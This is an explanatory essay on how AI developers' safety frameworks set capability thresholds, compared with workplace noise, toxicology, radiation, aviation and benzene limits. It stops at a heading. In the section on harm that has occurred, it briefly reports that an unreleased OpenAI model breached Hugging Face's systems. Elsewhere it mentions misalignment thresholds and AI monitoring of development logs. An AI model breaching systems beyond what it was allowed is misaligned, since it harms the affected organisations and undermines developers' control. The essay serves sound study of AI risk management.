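# Setting hazard thresholds in advance: how AI safety frameworks define dangerous capability and unacceptable risk

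## What a hazard threshold is and what it triggers

A hazard threshold is a level of danger set in advance, together with a response that follows when something crosses it. Regulators have long set such thresholds for factory noise and for lead in drinking water. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have set them for what those models can do. For example, a company might decide that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon would need stronger protection than an ordinary chatbot, before it has such a model. It writes this down in a policy called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day.

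Safety specialists give separate meanings to several words that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone is near it. Exposure is how much contact people have with the hazard. Harm is the damage itself, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a metal press that runs at 95 decibels is a hazard even in an empty hall. A worker who stands beside it every day is exposed to the hazard, and the harm may be hearing loss after some years. The size of the risk depends on how loud the press is, how many hours the worker spends near it and whether they wear earmuffs.

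### Workplace noise

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets its lowest threshold for workplace noise, called the action level, at an average of 85 decibels over an eight-hour day. (The unit is the A-weighted decibel, which roughly adjusts for the human ear's sensitivity to different pitches.) An employer whose workers reach this level must monitor the noise, tell the workers the results, test their hearing every year, train them and offer them free hearing protectors, but does not have to shut down the machinery.

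OSHA's permissible exposure limit is five decibels higher, at 90. Above it, the employer must reduce workers' exposure as far as feasible, through quieter equipment or shorter turns at the machine. If that isn't enough, the employer must supply hearing protectors and make sure workers wear them. OSHA forbids only the exposure, so a loud press may keep running beside workers who wear earmuffs.

OSHA uses hearing tests, rather than either of these figures, to determine whether a particular worker has suffered an injury. The employer compares each yearly test with the worker's first one. An average worsening of 10 decibels or more at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz, in either ear, is a "standard threshold shift" and calls for follow-up. The employer must enter the case in its injury log if work contributed to the shift and the worker's hearing in that ear is also at least 25 decibels worse than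 the test's zero point, which represents normal hearing.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency that can recommend limits but cannot enforce them, considers OSHA's limit too lenient. In *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), NIOSH proposed 85 decibels as the limit itself. The two agencies also differ over louder noise for shorter times. OSHA halves the permitted time for every 5 decibels, NIOSH for every 3. If L is the noise level and T the permitted hours per day, the rules are:

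OSHA: T = 8 / 2^((L − 90) / 5)

NIOSH: T = 8 / 2^((L − 85) / 3)

For the press at 95 decibels, OSHA's rule allows four hours a day and NIOSH's about 48 minutes.

NIOSH also estimated that noise averaging 90 decibels over a 40-year working life would impair the hearing of an extra 25 workers in 100. At 85 decibels, it would impair the hearing of an extra 8 in 100. NIOSH counted workers as impaired if their hearing levels, averaged over both ears and four pitches from 1,000 to 4,000 hertz, exceeded 25 decibels. It excluded impairment that would have occurred without the noise, such as from aging. A threshold marks the point at which somebody has decided to act, and harm can begin well below it, as it does for the workers whose hearing would be impaired even at the stricter limit.

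### The if-then structure of an AI framework

An AI safety framework follows the same pattern. If a model can do a certain thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. Turning a vague worry into such a rule takes several steps.

The developer starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to a particular harm. For misuse, this includes who would misuse the model and which steps they can't manage today. The developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes capabilities that would pose unacceptable risk without added safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. Misuse thresholds often concern uplift, the increase in a person's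 chance of success from using the model.

The next step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do. A careless evaluation can miss a dangerous ability, so testers try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Google tries to give its models the extra software and computing power that outsiders would probably add. If the evaluations indicate that the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Others, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access, govern how the model is used. Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the work may continue.

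A capability threshold describes a hazard. Developers account for exposure to that hazard through the safeguards they require, and they disagree about when exposure begins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model at the lower level needs safeguards against misuse before public release, and security controls during development. A model at the upper level needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, presumably because a model that can break into well-defended computers may do damage before release, either through theft or through its own actions.

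On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this upper level for cybersecurity. As a result, the company paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, isolated its testing environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, was still on hold on 18 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the level and required stronger safeguards.

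Such capabilities remained on the market after crossing the threshold. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it placed at the same upper level, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This is closer to OSHA's 90-decibel threshold than to a ban, because the hazard remains and the developer controls who is exposed to it.

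### Three frameworks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Older versions sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for one set of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is instead organized around four thresholds: non-novel chemical or biological weapons production, novel chemical or biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend), and automated research and development in key domains. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, in a separate column, what it believes the whole industry should do. It does not promise to carry out the industry recommendations unilaterally.

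OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023. The current version, Version 2, is dated 15 April 2025 and sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it introduces a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the older document as the foundation. A rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is under way, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026). OpenAI was still using the Critical label that November.

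Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. The April version added Tracked Capability Levels for misalignment and some of these areas, which cover significant risks at a lower level of capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level.

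Other companies have similar policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counted twelve companies that had published one. Nine used capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development. These counts predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

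### Why draw the line beforehand

Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer to read an ambiguous test result favorably, because whoever wants to release the model must argue against the company's own words. A developer that waits until a model is finished to decide what to do has by then spent months and a great deal of money on it, and its rivals may be about to release something similar, so it has reasons to prefer the favorable reading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, makes a milder claim in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds, that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc.

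Another reason is that protecting model weights against a determined thief takes too long to begin in the week before a launch. OpenAI designed its High level for self-improvement largely as an early warning, so that it would make its big investments in safety and security before a model reached Critical. Google sets "alert thresholds", which a model is supposed to reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. The gap between the two is a safety margin, left on purpose so that action starts before the point of danger, much like the five decibels between OSHA's action level and its limit.

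How much time a threshold gives a developer to prepare depends on whether the response to it already exists. When OpenAI published the 2025 version of its framework, it had not specified its safeguards for Critical models and said only that it would halt further development until it had. Google may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches a level, because it cannot always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is a fair reason, but waiting gives up some of the preparation time that comes from setting a threshold in advance.

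Publishing thresholds also lets employees, journalists and regulators compare what a company did with what it said it would do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But outsiders also need evidence about the model, and companies withhold some of it.

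### What people can dispute

Setting a hazard threshold in advance makes it easier to identify whether people disagree about the harm, the definition, the test or the response, though it does not settle the disagreement.

OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A cyberattack that closed hospitals and killed two hundred people would meet neither definition. Someone who thinks such an attack should count disagrees about what the threshold is for, and testing will not resolve that disagreement.

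People who agree on the harm may still disagree about which words or numbers should define it. For example, they may disagree about how much help to a would-be poisoner counts as "significant". In April 2026, Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for automated AI research because readers could take "doubling" to refer either to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026).

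Disputes about the test concern whether a given case has crossed the line. A worker who spends three hours beside the 95-decibel press and the rest of the day somewhere quiet has used 75 per cent of the daily allowance under OSHA's rule, but nearly four times the allowance under NIOSH's. Anthropic's research threshold has produced a similarly close case. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company's August risk report put the acceleration of its progress at less than the threshold factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

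A critic can accept that a developer has crossed a threshold and still object that its response is too weak. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had now met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its own plan for that event includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Its recommendations for the industry go further and say that developers should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal their models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit" to such recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that held back alone might only give the lead to less careful ones.

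## How exposure limits are set when the evidence is disputed

Toxicologists, radiation regulators and aircraft engineers have set thresholds for decades, usually with incomplete evidence and often over industry objections. They use a handful of methods to turn the evidence into a number. Each method combines measurements with judgments about how much harm people should have to tolerate, and the final number does not show which parts were measured and which were judged.

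### Safety factors in toxicology

Many poisons do no detectable harm below a certain dose, because the body can break down or excrete small amounts. To find a harmless dose, toxicologists give groups of animals different daily amounts and look for the highest one at which the animals fare no worse than untreated ones, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). They then divide it by uncertainty factors, usually 10 in case humans are more sensitive than the animals and another 10 in case some humans are more sensitive than others. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954.

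Suppose that rats receive 0, 10, 50 or 250 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day for two years, and that liver damage appears only in the group on 250. The NOAEL is 50, and the limit for humans is:

50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day

For a 70-kilogram adult, that comes to 35 milligrams a day. If the study had lasted only three months, or if even the lowest dose had done damage, the toxicologist would normally divide again by up to 10.

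The weakness of the NOAEL is that it depends on the study's design. If none of ten rats given a dose falls ill, the true rate of illness at that dose could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With fifty rats, the figure drops to 6 per cent. A small, cheap study is therefore more likely to miss an effect and produce a higher NOAEL and a looser limit, which rewards a manufacturer for doing less research.

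In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed an alternative, the benchmark dose. The toxicologist fits a curve to the results from all the groups, finds the dose at which illness rises by a chosen amount (often 10 per cent), and uses the lower end of the statistical uncertainty around that dose as the starting point. With this method, a small study tends to give a stricter limit because it leaves more uncertainty.

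Either way, regulators take the starting dose from the experiment and rely mostly on convention to get from that dose to a limit. A factor of 10 is a rule of thumb they use when they lack better data on the chemical itself. Experiments on rats also can't determine how many unusually sensitive people a limit ought to protect.

### Radiation and the linear no-threshold model

Dividing by 100 makes sense only if a harmless dose exists. Some effects of radiation, such as skin damage, have one. For these, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the limit some margin below the dose at which damage begins. Setting a limit for cancer is harder, because a larger dose makes cancer more likely without making it more severe, and nobody has found a dose at which the extra risk disappears.

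Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model, under which the added risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero:

added risk = k × dose

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice many national regulators follow, rounds k for fatal cancer to 5 per cent per sievert, or 0.05 per cent per rem, the American unit. At that rate, a dose of 10 rem would add half a percentage point to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and 1 rem would add a twentieth of a point. The NRC's annual limits are 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public.

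There is little dispute about the risk at high doses. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, the risk of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose, and the pattern holds down to about 10 rem, according to an ICRP passage that the NRC quotes in its proposed rule of July 2026. Below that, any effect is hard to detect because about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. If the linear model is right, a study would need about 100,000 people exposed to 10 rem and 100,000 who were not to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For 1 rem it would need about 10 million in each group, because an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people to detect.

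Opponents of the model argue that research has not shown clear harm at low doses. A July 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory concluded that studies had generally not shown significant harm from doses below 10 rem delivered slowly, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). The Health Physics Society, a professional body, likewise considers that below about 10 rem the observed effects "are not statistically different from zero". Opponents also argue that because cells repair damaged DNA, they may cope better with a small dose spread over a year than with the same dose all at once. The ICRP's value for k already includes a reduction for this, though the size of the reduction is a matter of judgment.

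The statistical argument is weak because studies of ordinary size would often find nothing significant at low doses even if the linear model were exactly right. Evidence against a large safe dose is more informative. *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), which the NRC cites, concluded that if a threshold for cancer exists at all, it is no higher than 1 rem. NRC staff had argued in 2012 that a threshold was biologically unlikely because, below it, either DNA repair would have to work perfectly or a single track of radiation would have to be incapable of doing damage. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a congressionally chartered advisory body, reviewed the studies of exposed populations in 2018 and recommended keeping the model, according to The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*.

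None of this proves that the line stays straight down to zero. When the NRC adopted the model for its 1991 rules, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, and it chose the model as a matter of policy. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the model. The petitioners had argued that low doses are good for people.

### The executive order of May 2025

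Under the linear model, every dose carries some risk, so regulators also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already below the dose limit.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. Trump complained that such models "lack sound scientific basis" and force nuclear plants to protect people against less radiation than occurs naturally. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, quoted this complaint in *The Dirty Little Secret of the Nuclear Executive Order* (2025) and warned that the order could allow public doses 100 to 1,000 times higher than today's.

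The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 15 July, the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its own rules while keeping the linear model. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), called the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for regulatory use. It also considered declaring a safe dose for cancer, but decided that the evidence did not support one.

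The NRC objected to how people had applied the principle. "Reasonably" was supposed to mean that an operator could stop once further reductions cost more than they were worth. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost, where one person-rem is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. At the ICRP's rate, that is roughly $10 million for each death prevented. According to the NRC, many operators spent well above its benchmark because they came to feel they had to apply any available reduction. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to a rule that drivers must stay under 55 miles per hour and also drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable.

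The NRC would replace ALARA with a series of doses below the limit, each triggering stronger precautions, much like OSHA's action level for noise. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the main limits would not change. The Committee's warning has therefore not come true so far. But some workers could exceed the annual limit if their doses over several years stayed within limits, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case.

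Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that the change would remove companies' incentive to keep up practices that protect people. The linear model gives this objection some support, because it implies that a worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 40 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 10 per cent. Workers' protection therefore depends largely on keeping doses well below the limit, and the NRC is relying on its new trigger levels and the industry's habits to keep them there. The NRC estimates that the change would save the whole industry a modest $9.5 million or so a year, excluding benefits it could not quantify. Nieh expects the main gain to be faster design of new reactors.

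The order gave the NRC 18 months to issue final rules, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. That period ended on 23 November 2026. Texas Public Radio reported in August that the radiation rule could take effect early in 2027. The NRC's reading of the science hardly changed between 2021 and 2026. It used the same model in both years but changed its mind about how much caution the model justifies.

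### Limits stated as a risk of death

Regulators can also set the limit as a probability and leave the employer or manufacturer to work out how to meet it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did this in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), where it divided risks into three bands.

| Band | Annual risk of death to an individual | What the HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop the activity or reduce the risk, except in extraordinary circumstances |
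| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep the risk there, usually without further measures |

A company with 2,000 workers at the upper limit would expect two deaths a year. The HSE based the 1 in 1,000 limit on the most dangerous jobs that British society already tolerated, such as certain kinds of mining. Statistics could show how many miners died each year, but the HSE itself decided that their risk was the most any large group of workers should bear. The limit for the public is ten times stricter, on the view that people who gain little from a risk, and did not choose it, should bear less of it.

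The HSE also treats one large accident differently from many small ones. It proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at once should be considered intolerable if it was likely to happen at a single site more often than once in 5,000 years.

Limits expressed as probabilities can be compared across fields. The American limit for workers is 5 rem a year. By the ICRP's rate, a year at that limit adds about 1 in 400 to a worker's chance of eventually dying of cancer, more than twice the HSE's upper limit. The ICRP recommends an average of 2 rem a year, which adds 1 in 1,000.

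### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that a failure which would probably destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", and they interpret this as an average of no more than one in a billion for each hour of flight. The figure came from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance among them:

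(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The 100 was frankly a guess, and "no worse than before" was a choice about how much safety to ask for.

No manufacturer can check this by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the maximum the target allows. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as a fault in a shared power supply, they fail together once in 10 million hours and miss the target by a factor of 100.

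The calculation also depends on what the engineers expect people to do. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a false activation of an automatic control system on the 737 MAX. The pilots of two flights, in 2018 and 2019, could not do so, and 346 people died.

Aviation has the most famous numerical safety target of any industry, but its regulators do not ask for a failure probability for mistakes in software. Instead, they require a stricter development process where a software failure would be more dangerous. This is sensible because a worn part fails at random, at a rate engineers can estimate from similar parts, while a programming error produces the same failure whenever the right conditions arise.

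### The benzene case

In the late 1970s a dispute over benzene forced American judges to decide what a regulator must prove before it tightens a limit. Benzene is a liquid that evaporates easily. It is present in gasoline, and manufacturers use it to make solvents, pesticides and other chemicals. In 1971 the federal government adopted a workplace air limit of 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours, from the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body. That limit was meant to prevent blood disorders other than cancer.

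Evidence then accumulated that benzene causes leukemia, at least at high exposures. In 1974 NIOSH saw no need to change the limit. Two years later it called the link to leukemia conclusive and recommended the lowest possible limit, although it still lacked data on how the risk varied with dose. In 1977 it reported at least five times the expected rate of leukemia among workers at two Ohio plants. NIOSH wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been between zero and 15 ppm, and OSHA later conceded that the study did not show leukemia at low exposures.

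OSHA cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in February 1978. Its general policy for substances that cause cancer was to presume that no exposure is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. When it invited comments on the proposal, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

There was little direct evidence about exposure at 10 ppm. Dow Chemical had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where it would have expected 0.2, and none of the three appeared to have breathed more than 9 ppm. But all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. OSHA also argued from safety factors, noting that regulators customarily divide the lowest harmful level by 10 to 100. Nobody disputed that benzene could cause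 blood disorders at 25 to 40 ppm, and dividing 25 ppm by those factors gives a limit between 2.5 and 0.25 ppm. OSHA concluded only that the limit should be well below 10 ppm, and never argued that these disorders justified a limit of 1 ppm.

The new limit would have required about $266 million in capital spending and up to $205 million in first-year running costs to reduce the exposure of about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA refused to rely on that estimate and offered none of its own, because it considered the benefits impossible to quantify. Oil companies and other benzene users sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule.

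At the Supreme Court argument, Justice John Paul Stevens remarked, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," according to the law review note *The Benzene Case*. On 2 July 1980 the Court upheld the appeals court by five votes to four. Stevens (1980) wrote the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, though no opinion had the full support of a majority. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk of serious harm to health, but it had instead left industry to prove that a safe level existed.

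Stevens gave two examples to show what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapor that was 2 per cent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant". He left OSHA to judge the risks in between, and said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could also use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

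OSHA has since used a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as a working guide. That is far stricter than the HSE's upper limit of one in a thousand per year. A British worker who spent 45 years at that limit would face a total risk of about 44 in 1,000. Even the industry's estimate of benzene deaths was not far below Stevens's example. Two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers is a risk of about 1 in 2,000 over 45 years.

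Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had told OSHA to protect every worker as far as feasible on the best available evidence, and had never required it to prove a significant risk first. His stronger objection was practical. When scientists know that a substance is harmful but cannot yet measure how harmful, a regulator may be unable to make the finding that Stevens demanded, and workers would keep breathing the substance while the research went on. Stevens replied that OSHA could monitor workers exposed below the limit and lower it if the results were bad. Monitoring helps with a disease that doctors can catch early, but it also means learning from workers who may already have been harmed.

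Two members of the majority, writing separately, came close to agreeing with Marshall that this was a question of policy. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that whether a risk is significant is a "policy judgment" for the agency. Justice William Rehnquist thought that Congress had avoided such a basic choice that the relevant part of the law was unconstitutional.

By 1987 researchers had much of the data that OSHA had lacked. In *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987), Rinsky and colleagues estimated each worker's total exposure in ppm-years, so that ten years at 4 ppm counts as 40. Leukemia deaths were only 9 per cent above the expected number among workers with less than 40 ppm-years. They were about three times the expected number from 40 to 199 ppm-years, about 12 times in the next group, and about 66 times in the highest. A worker who spent 40 years at the old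 limit of 10 ppm would have accumulated 400 ppm-years.

In September 1987 OSHA again set the limit at 1 ppm, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm. The new rule, *Benzene* (1987), took effect that December and, unlike the earlier one, stayed in force. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that during the delay about 9,600 workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 to more than 10 ppm.

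OSHA set the benzene limit at 1 ppm, the same as in 1978, although the evidence had improved enormously. According to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), OSHA's own analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at that level, ten times Stevens's example of a risk that might well be significant. NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm, but OSHA chose 1 ppm because of what it judged industry could feasibly achieve. Researchers had established that benzene causes leukemia and roughly how fast the risk rises with exposure, but they could not establish who should bear the burden of proof while data were missing, or whether 10 deaths per 1,000 workers was acceptable to keep the industry running.

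### What AI developers lack

All of these methods rely on evidence that connects the size of a hazard to the amount of harm. A toxicologist can measure both in the same experiment by recording each dose and the liver damage that follows. An AI developer has a model's test scores but, for the worst harms, no data on how much harm results. It would be unethical to collect that data by giving increasingly capable models to people who want to poison others. Developers can run supervised trials on harmless stand-in tasks, but these end well before any harm would occur.

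Safety factors are hard to apply to AI models because test scores, unlike doses of benzene, can't be meaningfully divided. A model that scores 40 per cent on a biology test is not half as dangerous as one that scores 80. The safety margin below Google's Critical Capability Levels is based on the same idea as the toxicologist's factor of 100, but Google has no past cases to show how wide the margin should be.

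Aviation regulators and the HSE could calculate rates of harm because aircraft had crashed and miners had died often enough. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and there is no record of AI-enabled disasters on that scale from which to calculate a rate. Smaller harms such as fraud and computer intrusions are common enough to count, so risk estimates for cybersecurity can draw on more data than those for biological weapons, but a developer still has to extrapolate from frequent small harms to rare enormous ones. Radiation scientists extrapolate in the other direction, from high doses, where they have solid data, to low ones. An aircraft engineer can also multiply the small failure probabilities of two independent computers. A developer cannot do this with copies of the same model, because they share the same flaws and a trick that defeats one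 will probably defeat the rest.

The hazard also has to stay the same while people study it. Benzene has not changed since the 1940s, so Rinsky and colleagues could use old air samples to explain later deaths. AI developers replace their models within months, and a model can become more capable after its release as users build better tools around it. The people who might misuse it also learn. By the time researchers had several years of data on one model's harm, few people would still be using it.

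Developers have some advantages over the benzene researchers. They can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions, and where they host it themselves they can record how people use it, whereas Rinsky and colleagues had to fill gaps in the air samples by interpolation. Developers can therefore measure the hazard, and much of the exposure, fairly well. For the most serious harms, though, they are in a similar position to OSHA in 1978. They have good reason to think that the hazard is real, but no curve to show how much of it is too much. Someone then has to bear the burden of proof. When OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a critical level of ability, it put that burden on whoever wanted to show that the model was safe, as OSHA had tried to do with benzene.

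## Choosing what an AI threshold measures and how much risk to accept

A developer has to measure something, even without a curve that links a model's abilities to deaths. It can base its threshold on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, harm that has already occurred, or an estimate of future harm.

| What the threshold measures | When a developer can know it | Main weakness |
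|---|---|---|
| Training compute: the number of calculations that training takes | Before training starts | Reveals little about what the model can do |
| Capability: what the model can do in tests | During training and before release | Leaves out who would misuse the model and who could stop them |
| Harm that has occurred: deaths, damage, break-ins | Afterwards | Comes too late for a catastrophe |
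| Estimated risk: the probability and severity of future harm | Before release, if the estimate is any good | Depends on figures that nobody can measure well |

### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before it switches on a single chip. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute = 6 × weights × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, or 12 followed by 24 zeros.

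The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and also counts compute used for later fine-tuning. The model in the example would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one, although nobody has found that danger begins at either threshold.

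*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it is only indirectly related to harm. More compute has usually produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, but neither relationship is reliable. Two developers could use the same amount of compute to train one model on novels and another on laboratory protocols, and only the second would be useful to someone trying to make a poison. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses more of the dangerous ones over time. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, could unlock new capabilities without as much training. A small model can also gain much of a large model's ability by training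 on its outputs, with a fraction of the compute.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models for closer examination. Similarly, a factory inspector could use the horsepower of each machine to decide which halls to visit first, but would still need a sound meter to measure the noise.

### Capability

Capability is a step closer to harm, and developers can test it directly. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity because the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company did not have to estimate how many criminals would get hold of Astra or how quickly the systems' owners would fix the flaws.

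Leaving out such questions makes a capability threshold practical, but the answers affect the risk. A model is more dangerous when there are more competent terrorists, for example. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid much less attention to how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict where few people would misuse the model or where society has good defenses. A developer that never estimates likelihood may also unknowingly hold its cybersecurity models to a stricter standard than its biology models.

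Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that it is hard to say how strong a safeguard should be when its threshold is not tied to a particular accident or attack. They also point out that performance tests do not reveal some harms at all, such as violations of fundamental rights. For example, an employer could use an ordinary model to discriminate against thousands of job applicants.

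### Harm that has occurred

A threshold based on actual harm needs no proxy. For example, OSHA requires an employer to follow up once tests show that a worker's hearing has worsened. AI developers also respond to incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and a two-week pause in some of its training after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company said the breach was only part of the reason, according to Free Press Journal.

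The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that safety frameworks concentrate on harms that may be immediate or irreversible and that typically give too little warning. A company can learn from a break-in and carry on, but a developer that waited for an engineered pandemic before acting would have a very reliable threshold that was crossed too late to prevent the harm.

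Small incidents and near misses are more helpful. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on them, mainly to improve their estimates of the larger risks.

### Estimated risk

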